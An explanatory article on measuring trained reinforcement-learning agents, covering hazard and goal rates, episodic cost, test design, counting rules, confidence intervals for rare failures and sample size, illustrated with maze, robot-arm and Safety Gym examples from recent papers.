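# Measuring how often trained agents enter hazards and reach goals: test rollouts, sample size and return distributions

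## What is measured when a trained agent is run

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated maze, a video game or a robot's workbench. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, so that it collects more reward. These terms also apply to a language model that writes code or steers a robot arm, where the policy is the model together with the software that turns its output into actions.

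After training, researchers run the policy many times in an environment they control and count how often it does things like drive a robot into a wall. They can't determine this by inspecting the neural network's weights.

*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) uses a maze of 15 by 15 cells with a goal and some lava. A short route of about 13 steps runs beside the lava, and a detour of about 39 steps avoids it. At every step the environment draws a new wind, which the agent cannot see, and an unfavourable wind pushes an agent on the short route into the lava. A rollout, or episode, is one complete run from the starting cell until the agent reaches the goal, falls into the lava or runs out of time. Because of the wind, an agent with the same policy and starting cell may reach the goal in one rollout and fall into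 the lava in the next.

### Four quantities

Suppose a researcher runs $N$ rollouts. For rollout $i$, let $H_i = 1$ if the agent enters a defined unsafe state at least once and $0$ otherwise, and let $G_i = 1$ if it reaches the goal and $0$ otherwise. Then

$$\text{hazard rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i, \qquad \text{goal rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i .$$

The hazard rate here is a share of rollouts, whereas in survival analysis it is a rate per unit of time.

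The other two quantities are sums within a single rollout. If rollout $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps, and step $t$ brings reward $r_{i,t}$ and a safety charge $c_{i,t}$, then

$$\text{return } R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} r_{i,t}, \qquad \text{episodic cost } C_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} c_{i,t}.$$

$N$ rollouts give one hazard rate and one goal rate, along with a return and a cost for each rollout. The return distribution describes how the returns vary across rollouts. Papers usually report its mean and sometimes add a measure of the worst returns, such as the mean over the worst tenth of rollouts. All of these figures estimate the values that infinitely many rollouts would give, and a confidence interval expresses how far off the estimates may be.

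In *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for safety research, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) train policies on discounted rewards and costs but test them on undiscounted sums. In training, a reward or cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step at time 500 would count less than 1% as much as one at the start. In testing, they average the plain sums over 128 episodes of the final policy and call the policy safe if its average cost is below 25. This budget is fairly generous. Where each step of contact with an obstacle costs one unit, a policy that touches an obstacle for 20 steps in every episode passes as safe, even though its hazard rate is 100%.

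### What has to stay fixed

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual procedure for a test. The evaluator freezes the policy and switches off exploration (the random deviations that help an agent discover better actions in training), unless random behaviour is itself under study. The evaluator then runs several episodes per scenario and seed, and keeps the raw log of every episode. Keeping the logs is easy to skip but worthwhile, because anyone can use them later to recount the results under a different rule.

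Freezing matters because if a policy keeps learning, the hundredth rollout tests a different policy from the first. Sometimes, though, researchers want to study adaptation itself. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained simulated network attackers on five address layouts and tested them on a sixth. They let only the meta-learning agents, which are trained to adapt quickly, update themselves during the test, and froze all the others. A meta-learning agent's score therefore reflects both its policy and its learning procedure, and a fair comparison has to make this clear.

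A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so reusing it reproduces the same maze layout or sequence of winds. If test seeds overlap with training seeds, the agent may have met the test cases before. *ForceHarness* (2026), a robotics study in which each seed fixes the layout and a hidden physical property, reserves seeds 9100 to 9149 for tests, uses 9000 to 9019 for development and draws its demonstrations from 20000 upwards. It also drops no test seed afterwards, since dropping those on which the agent failed would inflate the score. In *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all nine training runs, three on each of three small tasks, met the criterion for ending training. When the agents were then tested with frozen weights and fresh seeds, for 60 episodes on each task, they succeeded in only 36, 50 and 29.

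The starting states need a fixed distribution too, and software defaults can interfere with this. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that ProcGen, a suite of video games that generates its levels from a seeded program, picks the test levels from an unseeded generator unless the user intervenes, so two tests of the same frozen policy use different levels. In one comparison between two network designs, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 over three draws of levels. A researcher with only one draw could have reported either a significant difference or none.

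The time limit is part of the definition of success. In the windy corridor, a limit of 30 steps would give the cautious 39-step detour a goal rate of zero. *Evaluation*, a documentation page for the training library Syllabus, advises users to wrap the test environment in the same time-limit code as the training environment. *SegDAC* (2025) disables early endings so that all its test runs have equal length. This makes total rewards comparable between runs, but the evaluator must then decide whether an agent that reaches the goal and later leaves it has succeeded.

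Many policies output a probability for each action, and the test software either samples an action from those probabilities or always takes the most probable one, which makes the policy deterministic. Keshari ran the same frozen policies both ways. In the game heist, where a level is worth 10 points or nothing, the sampled policies completed about 29% of unfamiliar levels and the deterministic versions about 5%, while random play completed about 32%. In miner, the sampled policies averaged 5.93 points and the deterministic versions 0.60, with random play at 1.17. In fruitbot, however, the deterministic versions scored higher (25.79 against 22.89). No correction factor converts one kind of result into the other, so a report has to state which was used. Keshari found that nine of eleven published codebases that test on unfamiliar levels had no explicit choice at the point where the test calls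 the policy.

When a safety aid protects an agent during training, the relevant measurement depends on whether the aid stays on in deployment. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) train simulated walking robots with a recovery controller, which takes over whenever the robot leaves a region that the designer has marked as safe. They define the return and the share of time spent outside the safe region in two ways, once for the main policy with the controller and once for the main policy alone. Training logs contain only the assisted share, because the controller always intervenes. Daneshmand and colleagues expect the controller to stay on in deployment, so the assisted return is a relevant number for them. The controller can still fail, and on one four-legged robot 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*,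 Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) instead use an older, functional policy to help the agent through training and then remove it, so the relevant goal rate is the one the new policy reaches alone.

Penalties and automatic stops are aids of the same kind. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, train agents in the survival game Craftax under rules such as a ban on killing harmless animals. One of their training set-ups ends the episode at the first violation. If the test kept this stop, it would miss any violations the agent would have committed after that step, and the agent would look restrained even if it had not learned restraint. They therefore run every agent in the same test environment, where a detector counts violations without penalising the agent or ending the episode.

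### Logs and training curves

Test rollouts take time, and on a physical robot they can damage or destroy the hardware. Evaluators may therefore want to estimate the hazard and goal rates from existing data instead.

The windy corridor shows how recorded behaviour can mislead. The expert who supplied the recordings could see the wind and stepped forward on the short route only when it was favourable, so in the recordings a step forward beside the lava almost never ends badly. An agent that cannot see the wind will step forward regardless. In every training run, three standard methods that learned from these recordings settled on the short route and reached the goal in 51.3% of test rollouts. Huang and colleagues designed their own method to assume bad outcomes for actions the expert did not take. It chose the detour in every test episode and reached the goal 91.9% of the time on average.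 More recordings of the same sort would not have helped the standard methods, because environments with different dangers can produce identical recordings when something hidden influences both the action and its result. Running the policy avoids this problem because it tests the policy's own actions in whatever wind occurs.

Training curves are also misleading because they usually show a running average over recent episodes, and the policy changed during those episodes, so the average does not describe any single policy. Six of the eleven codebases in Keshari's audit report such averages as test results. Keshari did not measure how much these averages differ from a fixed policy's results, and does not claim that any published number is wrong. Curriculum methods distort the curve further by changing the mix of training tasks as the agent improves, and *Evaluation* recommends periodic tests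 on uniformly sampled tasks instead.

### Counting rules

Even with a frozen policy and a clean test, two people can report very different numbers from the same rollouts if one counts episodes and the other counts steps. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) trains a maze-walking robot and reports a success rate of 100% over 100 episodes, with wall collisions in fewer than 5% of steps. An episode lasts about 350 steps, so a 5% collision rate would mean about 1,750 collision steps in the whole test. Those steps could fill five episodes or be spread across all 100. If wall contact is the hazard, collisions in 5% of steps are therefore compatible with a per-episode hazard rate of either 5% or 100%.

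A formula connects the two units under one assumption. If each step carries the same chance $p$ of an unsafe event, independently of all other steps, then a rollout of $T$ steps contains at least one with probability

$$h = 1 - (1-p)^T .$$

A 0.1% chance of entering a hazard at each step becomes a chance of about 10% over 100 steps and about 63% over 1,000 steps. A designer who wants a hazard rate of 1% over 1,000 steps needs a per-step chance of roughly one in 100,000.

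Independence sometimes holds, as in another maze from Huang and colleagues' experiments. Its short route has three swamp cells, each active with probability 0.30 at every step, and an active cell traps the agent for the rest of the episode. A policy that walks straight through should get past all three with probability $0.7^3$, or 34.3%. Three of the methods they tested walked straight through and succeeded 34.7% of the time.

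Unsafe steps more often come in clumps, because an agent that enters a hazard tends to stay there for a while. If 0.1% of all steps are unsafe but they come in stretches of ten, a rollout of 1,000 steps contains a tenth of a stretch on average. The hazard rate is then at most about 10%, whereas the formula gave 63%. The conversion is a rough guide when only a per-step figure exists. If the logs are available, it is better to count rollouts directly.

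The unit matters just as much when a safety guarantee is given per action. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) filters the actions of an agent that operates a phone. A model scores the risk of each proposed tap or swipe, and only actions below a threshold run automatically. The user sets a harm budget, for example 1%. If each automatic action has an independent 1% chance of harm, a task with 20 of them has about an 18% chance of including at least one harmful action. Feng and colleagues describe the budget as a share of automatic actions, but their formula averages over all proposed actions, including those the filter blocks. If the filter blocks half of them, up to 2% of the actions that run may be harmful.

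Software flags can undercount events without anyone noticing. Craftax's built-in achievement flags register only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so an agent that kills ten cows leaves the same flag as an agent that kills one. This does not affect a hazard rate, which depends only on whether an event happened, but it invalidates episodic cost, because that requires the number of events. The standard deviation also becomes uninformative, since a count that can only be 0 or 1 and has mean $m$ must have standard deviation $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. Singh and colleagues instead count deaths from changes in the game state, and two deaths in one step count as two.

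The last error is to count only the rollouts that finish first, which over-represents short ones. Suppose a policy falls into lava at step 10 in half of its rollouts and reaches the goal at step 40 in the other half, so its true hazard rate is 50%. A researcher runs ten copies of the maze side by side, restarts each copy as soon as it finishes, and keeps the first ten results. By step 30, almost nine rollouts on average have ended in lava, and none has had time to reach the goal. The reported hazard rate will be close to 90%. If the policy instead failed slowly, by getting lost until time ran out, the same method would underestimate its failure rate.

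Testing for a fixed number of steps causes a milder form of the same problem, because the episodes still unfinished at the cut-off tend to be long. Singh and colleagues test each agent in 64 parallel copies for 4,096 steps. Each copy completes about a dozen episodes, so losing one at the end changes the results little, though it would change them a lot if the test lasted only one or two episode lengths. Keshari's remedy is to take the same number of episodes from every copy.

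### Why the two rates belong together

An agent that stands still in the starting cell never touches the lava or reaches the goal, so its hazard rate and goal rate are both zero. Any method that lowers the hazard rate may have done so by teaching the agent to do less, and we can't determine whether it did from the hazard rate alone.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose AI models that control robot arms on a benchmark of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, then adds a safety layer, also called LEASH, which reviews the task and each action before it runs. Every run gets exactly one of three labels: harm if it meets the harm criterion, even if the robot also completes the task; safe success if it meets only the success criterion; and safe incomplete if it meets neither. A robot that delivers a cup but carries it over a laptop is therefore labelled as harm. The harm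 label also covers situations that would probably have caused damage without intervention, and on some tasks it covers merely trying to grasp the dangerous object.

Zhu and colleagues print the harm and safe success rates, and the safe incomplete share is what remains. In the simulated tasks, as percentages of runs:

| System | Harm | Safe success | Safe incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 | 79.0 | 9.8 |
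| GPT-6 Astra with LEASH | 0.0 | 80.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 | 23.2 | 15.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna with LEASH | 12.7 | 51.1 | 36.2 |
| Dream API | 0.0 | 28.2 | 71.8 |
| PokeBot RoboAPI | 59.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 |

The top four rows are based on 276 runs each. The last two rows, both for commercial robot-control services, are based on 39 runs of an adapted subset of tasks and are not directly comparable with the others. Starting states also varied slightly, because when a weak model repeatedly failed to pick up an object, the researchers restarted the run with the object already in the gripper. Most of those restarts involved GPT-6 Luna.

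With LEASH, GPT-6 Astra improves on both printed rates, but more of its runs are incomplete. In whole runs, harm fell from 31 to none, safe successes rose from 218 to 223, and incomplete runs rose from 27 to 53. On balance, most of the avoided harmful runs became incomplete runs. That may well be a good tradeoff when the alternative is a phone in a bowl of water, but the harm rate alone does not show it.

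The Dream API performed much like an agent that stands still. It caused no harm, and its only safe successes came from tasks where the right response is to refuse or stop. In 29 of the benchmark's 92 simulated tasks, the instruction itself is dangerous, and any run without harm counts as a safe success. An agent that never moved would therefore score 0% harm and about 32% safe success on the full simulated set.

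## A hazard maze: what 10, 100 and 1,000 rollouts can show

The maze with three swamp cells is a good first example for sample size because its true hazard rate can be calculated by hand. Huang and colleagues laid it out as a 9-by-5 grid. Each swamp cell is active with probability 0.30 at every step, and a detour through a lower corridor avoids all three.

An agent that cannot see which cells are active, and spends one step in each, gets stuck with probability

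$$1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657 .$$

Waiting in front of the swamp does not improve these odds, because the next draw is independent of the last. Staying longer inside makes them worse, and an agent that spends two steps in each cell gets stuck with probability $1 - 0.7^6$, or 88%.

Besides the success rate, Huang and colleagues report a detour rate, the share of episodes in which the agent enters the lower corridor before any swamp cell. The detour rate helps distinguish good choices from luck, because an agent that crosses the swamp and survives raises only the success rate. Their method scored 100% on both. The three standard methods that walked straight through the swamp had a detour rate of 0%. A fourth succeeded in only 17.6% of episodes, close to the 16.8% expected of an agent that spends five steps on swamp cells instead of three.

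These figures come from roughly 45,000 test episodes per method. Huang and colleagues tested each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from some point in training) on 300 episodes, averaged the results over the last 10% of checkpoints, and repeated the training five times. The three standard methods scored exactly 34.7%, or 104 out of 300, in all fifteen of their training runs, probably because every test used the same 300 environment seeds and the policies were deterministic. An agent that walks straight ahead would then meet the same 300 patterns of active cells in every test, so the 45,000 episodes would give no more information about the hazard rate than 300 do. The scores still contain the sampling error of those 300 patterns, even though they do not vary between training runs.

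### Rollouts as coin flips

A hazard rate of 66% is easy to notice. For a more realistic case, suppose that each swamp cell is active only 1.7% of the time. An agent that crosses in three steps then has a hazard rate of 5%, and one that takes six steps has a rate of just under 10%.

If rollouts are independent and each enters a hazard with the same probability $h$, then each is a flip of a biased coin. The result $H_i$ of one rollout is 0 or 1, so $H_i^2 = H_i$ and its variance is

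$$E[H_i^2] - E[H_i]^2 = h - h^2 = h(1-h).$$

Variances of independent results add, so the number of failures in $n$ rollouts has variance $nh(1-h)$. Dividing the count by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$. The observed hazard rate $\hat h$ therefore has standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}} .$$

In percentage points, this gives:

| True hazard rate | 10 rollouts | 100 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts |
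|---|---|---|---|
| 65.7% | 15.0 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Halving the standard error requires four times as many rollouts. With 300 episodes in the original maze, the standard error is 2.7 points, so a result within half a point of the calculated rate was somewhat lucky.

The estimated rate of a rare hazard has a small standard error in absolute terms but a large one relative to the rate. With 10 rollouts and a true rate of 5%, the standard error is larger than the rate. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. Estimating a 5% hazard rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value therefore takes about 475 rollouts, which would produce about 24 failures. An evaluator who has seen only two failures knows little about the rate, however many rollouts it took.

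These results hold only if the rollouts are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies failure probabilities for policies whose inner workings are unknown, requires each episode to start from a freshly sampled state, with all observation and action noise drawn afresh. Rerunning the same 300 seeds therefore does not add independent episodes.

### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

Most introductory courses teach the following 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval:

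$$\hat h \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat h(1-\hat h)}{n}} .$$

The normal-approximation interval works well for rates near 50% and large samples, but trained agents often have rates near 0 or 1, and evaluators often run few rollouts. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which looks for benchmark passes that agents did not earn, lists three faults under these conditions: the interval can extend below 0 or above 1, it covers the true value less often than it should, and it shrinks to a single point when the sample contains no events.

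The first fault appears in *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks for robot arms. With 10 episodes per task, the paper gives a 95% margin of about 30 percentage points near a success rate of 50% and about 19 points near 90%. The interval around 90% would therefore extend to about 109%.

The other two faults are more serious for safety work. Suppose the true hazard rate is 5% and a researcher runs 10 rollouts. About 60% of such experiments record no failures and give an interval from 0 to 0, which misses the true rate. A 95% interval should miss in only 5% of experiments. With 100 rollouts, it still misses 12% of the time. This happens because the formula estimates the spread from the observed rate. When the observed rate is zero, the estimated spread is also zero, even though ten clean rollouts don't prove that the agent is perfectly safe.

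The Wilson interval fixes this by calculating the spread from each candidate value of $h$ instead. It keeps every $h$ for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors:

$$(\hat h - h)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{h(1-h)}{n}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

This is a quadratic inequality in $h$, and its solutions lie between

$$\frac{\hat h + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat h(1-\hat h)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

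With no failures, the interval runs from 0 to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which is 28% for 10 rollouts. With one failure in 10, it runs from 2% to 40%, whereas the Wald interval runs from −9% to 29%.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of how to test agents that operate a computer, recommends the Wilson interval and describes its coverage as close to nominal even with three rollouts. This is true on average, but coverage can be lower at particular hazard rates, including low rates that are common in safety testing. If the true rate is 1.5%, the Wilson interval from 10 rollouts contains it only 86% of the time, because just one rollout that enters a hazard raises the interval's lower end to 1.8%.

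The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, never covers less than it promises. If $k$ of $n$ rollouts enter a hazard, its lower end $h_L$ and upper end $h_U$ solve

$$P(K \ge k \mid h_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(K \le k \mid h_U) = 0.025,$$

where $K$ is the number of failures in $n$ independent rollouts. (With no failures, the lower end is 0, and with nothing but failures, the upper end is 1.) In words, the upper end is the hazard rate at which so few failures would be a 1-in-40 fluke. *CORE-RL* uses this interval because the guarantee holds for every sample size and every failure probability. The price is width. For one failure in 10, it runs from 0.3% to 44.5%.

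A Bayesian analysis treats the hazard rate as uncertain. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes the values that seem plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. A Beta prior is convenient because the update only requires addition, with Beta$(a, b)$ becoming a Beta$(a+k,\ b+n-k)$ posterior. With $a = b = \tfrac12$, the middle 95% of the posterior is called the Jeffreys interval. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes both this interval and the Wilson interval as performing well in small samples.

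When a test records no failures, the choice of prior continues to matter in relative terms as data accumulate. After 1,000 clean rollouts, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% probability that the hazard rate is below 0.19%, while a uniform prior ($a=b=1$) gives 0.30%. Both are small, but a deployment with a million runs would have to plan for up to 1,900 failures under the Jeffreys prior or 3,000 under the uniform prior. An evaluator who reports a posterior for a clean test should therefore report the prior too.

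### No failures in *n* rollouts

For a clean test, only the upper limit is interesting, so it makes sense to spend the whole 5% error allowance on that side. If the true hazard rate is $h$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-h)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-h)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

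The approximation uses $\ln(1-h) \approx -h$, which is accurate for small $h$, and $\ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. This is the rule of three. Upper limits after a test with no failures are:

| Method | 10 rollouts | 100 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, two-sided | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 27.8% | 3.7% | 0.38% |
| Exact, two-sided | 30.8% | 3.6% | 0.37% |
| Jeffreys, two-sided | 21.7% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
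| Exact, one-sided | 25.9% | 3.0% | 0.30% |

Apart from the Wald interval, the methods agree fairly well. The number of rollouts matters much more than the choice between them.

An agent that enters a hazard in a quarter of its runs can thus still produce 10 clean rollouts. If an agent enters a hazard in 5% of its runs, the chance of seeing no entries in 10 rollouts is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. It takes 59 rollouts to bring that chance below 5%. The agent that crosses the milder maze in three steps would therefore enter no hazard in most ten-run tests.

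Evaluators can also use the rule to plan how many rollouts to run. To show with 95% confidence that a hazard rate is below 1%, they need about 300 rollouts without a failure, and for 0.1% about 3,000. Simulators can often supply that many, but tests on physical robots usually can't. Measuring the rate of even rarer failures by counting them takes a lot of computation, even in simulation.

If an evaluator planned for 300 clean rollouts and one fails, the test is still useful. The one-sided limit on the failure rate after one failure is about $4.7/n$, so 300 rollouts now support a limit of 1.6%, and supporting 1% would take about 470 rollouts with only one failure. An evaluator who fixes the agent and reruns only the failed case must not report 300 clean rollouts, because the repaired agent is a different policy and needs a new test.

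### Comparing two agents

Suppose the two agents in the milder maze, with true hazard rates of 5% and 10%, each get 20 rollouts. Adding up all combinations of the two failure counts gives the following probabilities:

| Result of the comparison | 20 rollouts each | 100 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| The safer agent has fewer failures | 61% | 89% |
| Tie | 21% | 4% |
| The more dangerous agent has fewer failures | 17% | 7% |

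With 20 rollouts per agent, a table of results would rank the more dangerous agent strictly ahead about one time in six. With 100 per agent, the ranking is usually right, but showing that the difference is not due to chance takes stronger evidence than getting the order right.

For that, the observed gap has to be large compared with its own standard error. The standard error of a gap between two independent rates is

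$$\sqrt{\frac{h_1(1-h_1) + h_2(1-h_2)}{n}} .$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap will itself fluctuate around the true one, so if the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would succeed only half the time. To succeed 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power), the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting it equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

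$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\bigl[h_1(1-h_1) + h_2(1-h_2)\bigr]}{(h_1-h_2)^2} .$$

For rates of 5% and 10%, this is $7.85 \times 0.1375 / 0.0025$, or about 430 rollouts for each agent. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of rollouts.

Published advice on sample size sometimes leaves out the difference between measuring one rate and comparing two. Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks or for resolving differences below 10 points between policies. A hundred episodes are enough to measure one policy's success rate on one task to within about 10 points, but telling 45% from 55% with 80% power takes about 390 episodes per policy. With 100 per policy, the chance of detecting that difference is only about 30%. Their overall scores are much more precise, as they acknowledge, because each combines 10 episodes on each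 of 120 tasks, or 1,200 in total. The best policy's overall success rate is 28%, plus or minus about 2.5 points.

Tests on physical robots often include too few trials to justify ranking the systems. *VoLo* (2026) presents a system that directs a robot through long household-style tasks, and tests each version in 42 physical trials (14 tasks, three times each). The intervals for three versions overlap heavily, and the paper does not claim a significant difference between them. With 42 trials per version and success rates near 50%, a comparison has 80% power only if the true gap is about 30 percentage points or more, so it would probably have missed a real improvement of 15 points.

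The data can sometimes distinguish two agents even when their intervals overlap. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the whole training set-up for a robot, including its simulator code and reward. On a reaching task, its system produced a working policy in 9 of 10 attempts and the coding agent Claude Code did so in 3 of 10. The 95% Wilson intervals are 60% to 98% and 11% to 60%, which overlap slightly before rounding. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly, gives a p-value of 0.02. Requiring intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference directly, because it effectively adds the two margins of error together, whereas independent errors partly cancel.

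Running both agents on the same seeds can make a comparison more sensitive. If some starting states are hard for every agent, both agents face them, so their difficulty has little effect on the measured difference. The fixed seeds in the swamp maze are useful for this, even though repeating them adds nothing to the estimate of a single agent's hazard rate. The comparison then requires a paired analysis, because the formula above assumes two independent samples.

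### Pass marks and the best checkpoint

Small samples can also lead an evaluator to the wrong decision. Je-Gal and colleagues count a trained policy as working if it succeeds in at least 16 of 20 test episodes. If the episodes were independent, a policy with a true success rate of 80% would fail this test 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 70% would pass it 24% of the time. The pass mark is clear and easy to automate, but passing does not establish a success rate of 80%.

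The distortion is larger when the evaluator tests many candidates and keeps the best. Training typically leaves behind a series of checkpoints, and it is tempting to test them all and publish the winner's score. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, each with a true success rate of exactly 80%, and each gets 20 independent test episodes. One checkpoint scores at least 19 out of 20 with probability

$$0.8^{20} + 20 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{19} = 0.069 .$$

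The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is $1 - 0.931^{20}$, or about 76%. The top-scoring checkpoint averages 95%, even though all 20 are equally good. In about one experiment in five, at least one checkpoint gets a perfect score.

The effect is just as strong for hazard rates. If all 20 checkpoints enter a hazard in 10% of rollouts, there is a 93% chance that at least one enters no hazards in its 20 rollouts. The rule of three does not apply to that checkpoint's result, because the evaluator picked the checkpoint for having entered no hazards.

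A confidence interval around the winner's score does not correct this bias, because it covers the uncertainty of a single test and ignores that the winner was picked from 20. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on a new set of rollouts does correct it. In the example, the new score would average 80%. Using the same seeds for every checkpoint reduces the bias somewhat, because the scores then tend to rise and fall together, but does not remove it.

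Huang and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by averaging over the last 10% of checkpoints instead of choosing one. But this average describes about 30 policies, and the hazard rate of the last one, if deployed alone, may be higher or lower. If the rates differ much between checkpoints, the final policy needs its own test. More rollouts of one policy cannot show how much hazard rates differ between separate training runs.

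### A violation probability of exactly zero

The rule of three implies that no finite number of clean rollouts can show that a hazard rate is zero. Yet *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) reports "a precisely zero violation probability" for its method. This may be an overstatement, depending on where the number came from.

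The test maze is a 5-by-5 grid with three unsafe cells between the start and the goal. At each decision, the agent picks a direction and one of two modes. In Normal mode, it moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards or stays put, so an agent walking past an unsafe cell has a 10% chance per step of slipping into it. In Shield mode, it moves as intended only 60% of the time, but it can't enter an unsafe cell because any move that would end in one leaves it where it is.

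Lin and colleagues did not run rollouts to test the learned policies. They computed the result from the model. The grid has 22 safe cells, and they merge the three unsafe ones into a single state, which makes 23 states. The calculation starts with probability 1 on the starting cell and updates all 23 probabilities one decision at a time:

$$\mu_{t+1}(j) = \sum_i \mu_t(i)\,P(j \mid i, \pi(i)),$$

where $\mu_t(i)$ is the probability of being in state $i$ after $t$ decisions and $\pi(i)$ is the policy's choice there. The agent stops on reaching the goal or the unsafe state. After 60 decisions, the probability that has collected in the unsafe state is the violation probability. The 65.7% for the swamp maze is a calculation of the same kind, done by hand.

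A zero from such a calculation has no sampling error. It means that no sequence of slips within 60 decisions takes this policy into an unsafe cell, so a confidence interval over rollouts would be pointless. To achieve this, the learning algorithm had to discover where to use Shield mode. The two rival methods in the paper could also choose that mode, but their policies had high violation probabilities.

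Lin and colleagues trained 100 policies from different random seeds and averaged their violation probabilities. The average was zero, and since a probability can't be negative, all 100 policies were safe. But the 100 training runs are only a sample. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of training runs could still produce an unsafe policy. The paper's theory doesn't rule this out, because its safety guarantee covers the policy that training approaches in the limit, and Lin and colleagues state that it does not extend to a policy after finite training.

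The other limit is how well the model matches the environment. In the grid, the two are identical. In the second test, a simulated car must drive around a barrier of hazards, and the model reduces the continuous simulator to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. It was built by trying each manoeuvre from a fixed set of positions, with four headings and two speeds, so every manoeuvre in the model starts from exactly one of these configurations. A real drive in the simulator would soon leave them, and the computed zero would then no longer apply.

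If the zero had come from ten rollouts of each of the 100 policies, those 1,000 clean rollouts would bound the policies' average hazard rate at 0.3%, which is weaker than a computed zero. But if they were run in the original car simulator, they would include the positions and speeds that the reduced model leaves out. For judging the car, they would then be more useful than an exact answer about the reduced model.

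### When ten rollouts are enough

Small tests are enough to detect large differences. In the original swamp maze, an agent that crosses blindly has a 4% chance of surviving three rollouts in a row, and a chance of $0.343^{10}$, or about 1 in 44,000, of surviving 10. Ten rollouts without entering a hazard therefore almost certainly rule out blind crossing, although they are still consistent with a hazard rate of 25%.

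*Reinforcement learning enabled turnkey soliton generation in a 4H-SiC microresonator* (2026) compares a trained agent with four simpler controllers at starting a soliton, a stable pulse of light, in a microscopic resonator. Three of the controllers follow a fixed voltage ramp, and they succeeded in 21, 39 and 33 of 50 trials each. The fourth, a rule called AIMD, succeeded in 82 of 100. The upper limit of its 95% Wilson interval is 88.3%, below the trained agent's lower limit of 93.0%, so more trials would be unlikely to change the conclusion that the agent is better. There are too few trials to tell whether AIMD, at 82%, is better than the best ramp, at 78%. If those were the true rates, detecting the difference with 80% power would take nearly 1,600 trials of each controller.

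A single rollout can also be enough to refute an absolute claim. If a developer states that an agent never enters a hazard, one verified entry disproves it, regardless of sample size.

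## Simulated navigation and running: safe on average, unsafe in the worst episodes

A hazard rate counts a robot that is in a danger zone for one step the same as one that stays there for 300 steps. Research on safe reinforcement learning therefore often measures the amount of unsafe behaviour in each episode, called the episodic cost, and averages it over episodes, though the average can hide a few very bad episodes.

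### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

A widely used family of simulated robot tasks began with OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A robot in a cluttered arena has to drive to a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. The simplest robot, Point, can only turn and move forwards or backwards. The main dangers, called hazards, are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through but should avoid. Some arenas add fragile vases, fixed pillars or moving objects called gremlins.

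At each step, the environment returns a cost of 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise, separately from the reward. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a new random layout so that the agent cannot memorise a route. Task names combine the robot, the job and the difficulty. In PointGoal1, for example, the Point robot drives to goals and incurs a cost only for entering hazards.

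*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) moved these tasks to a maintained version of the physics software and added new ones. In the running tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for moving forward but must stay within a speed limit.

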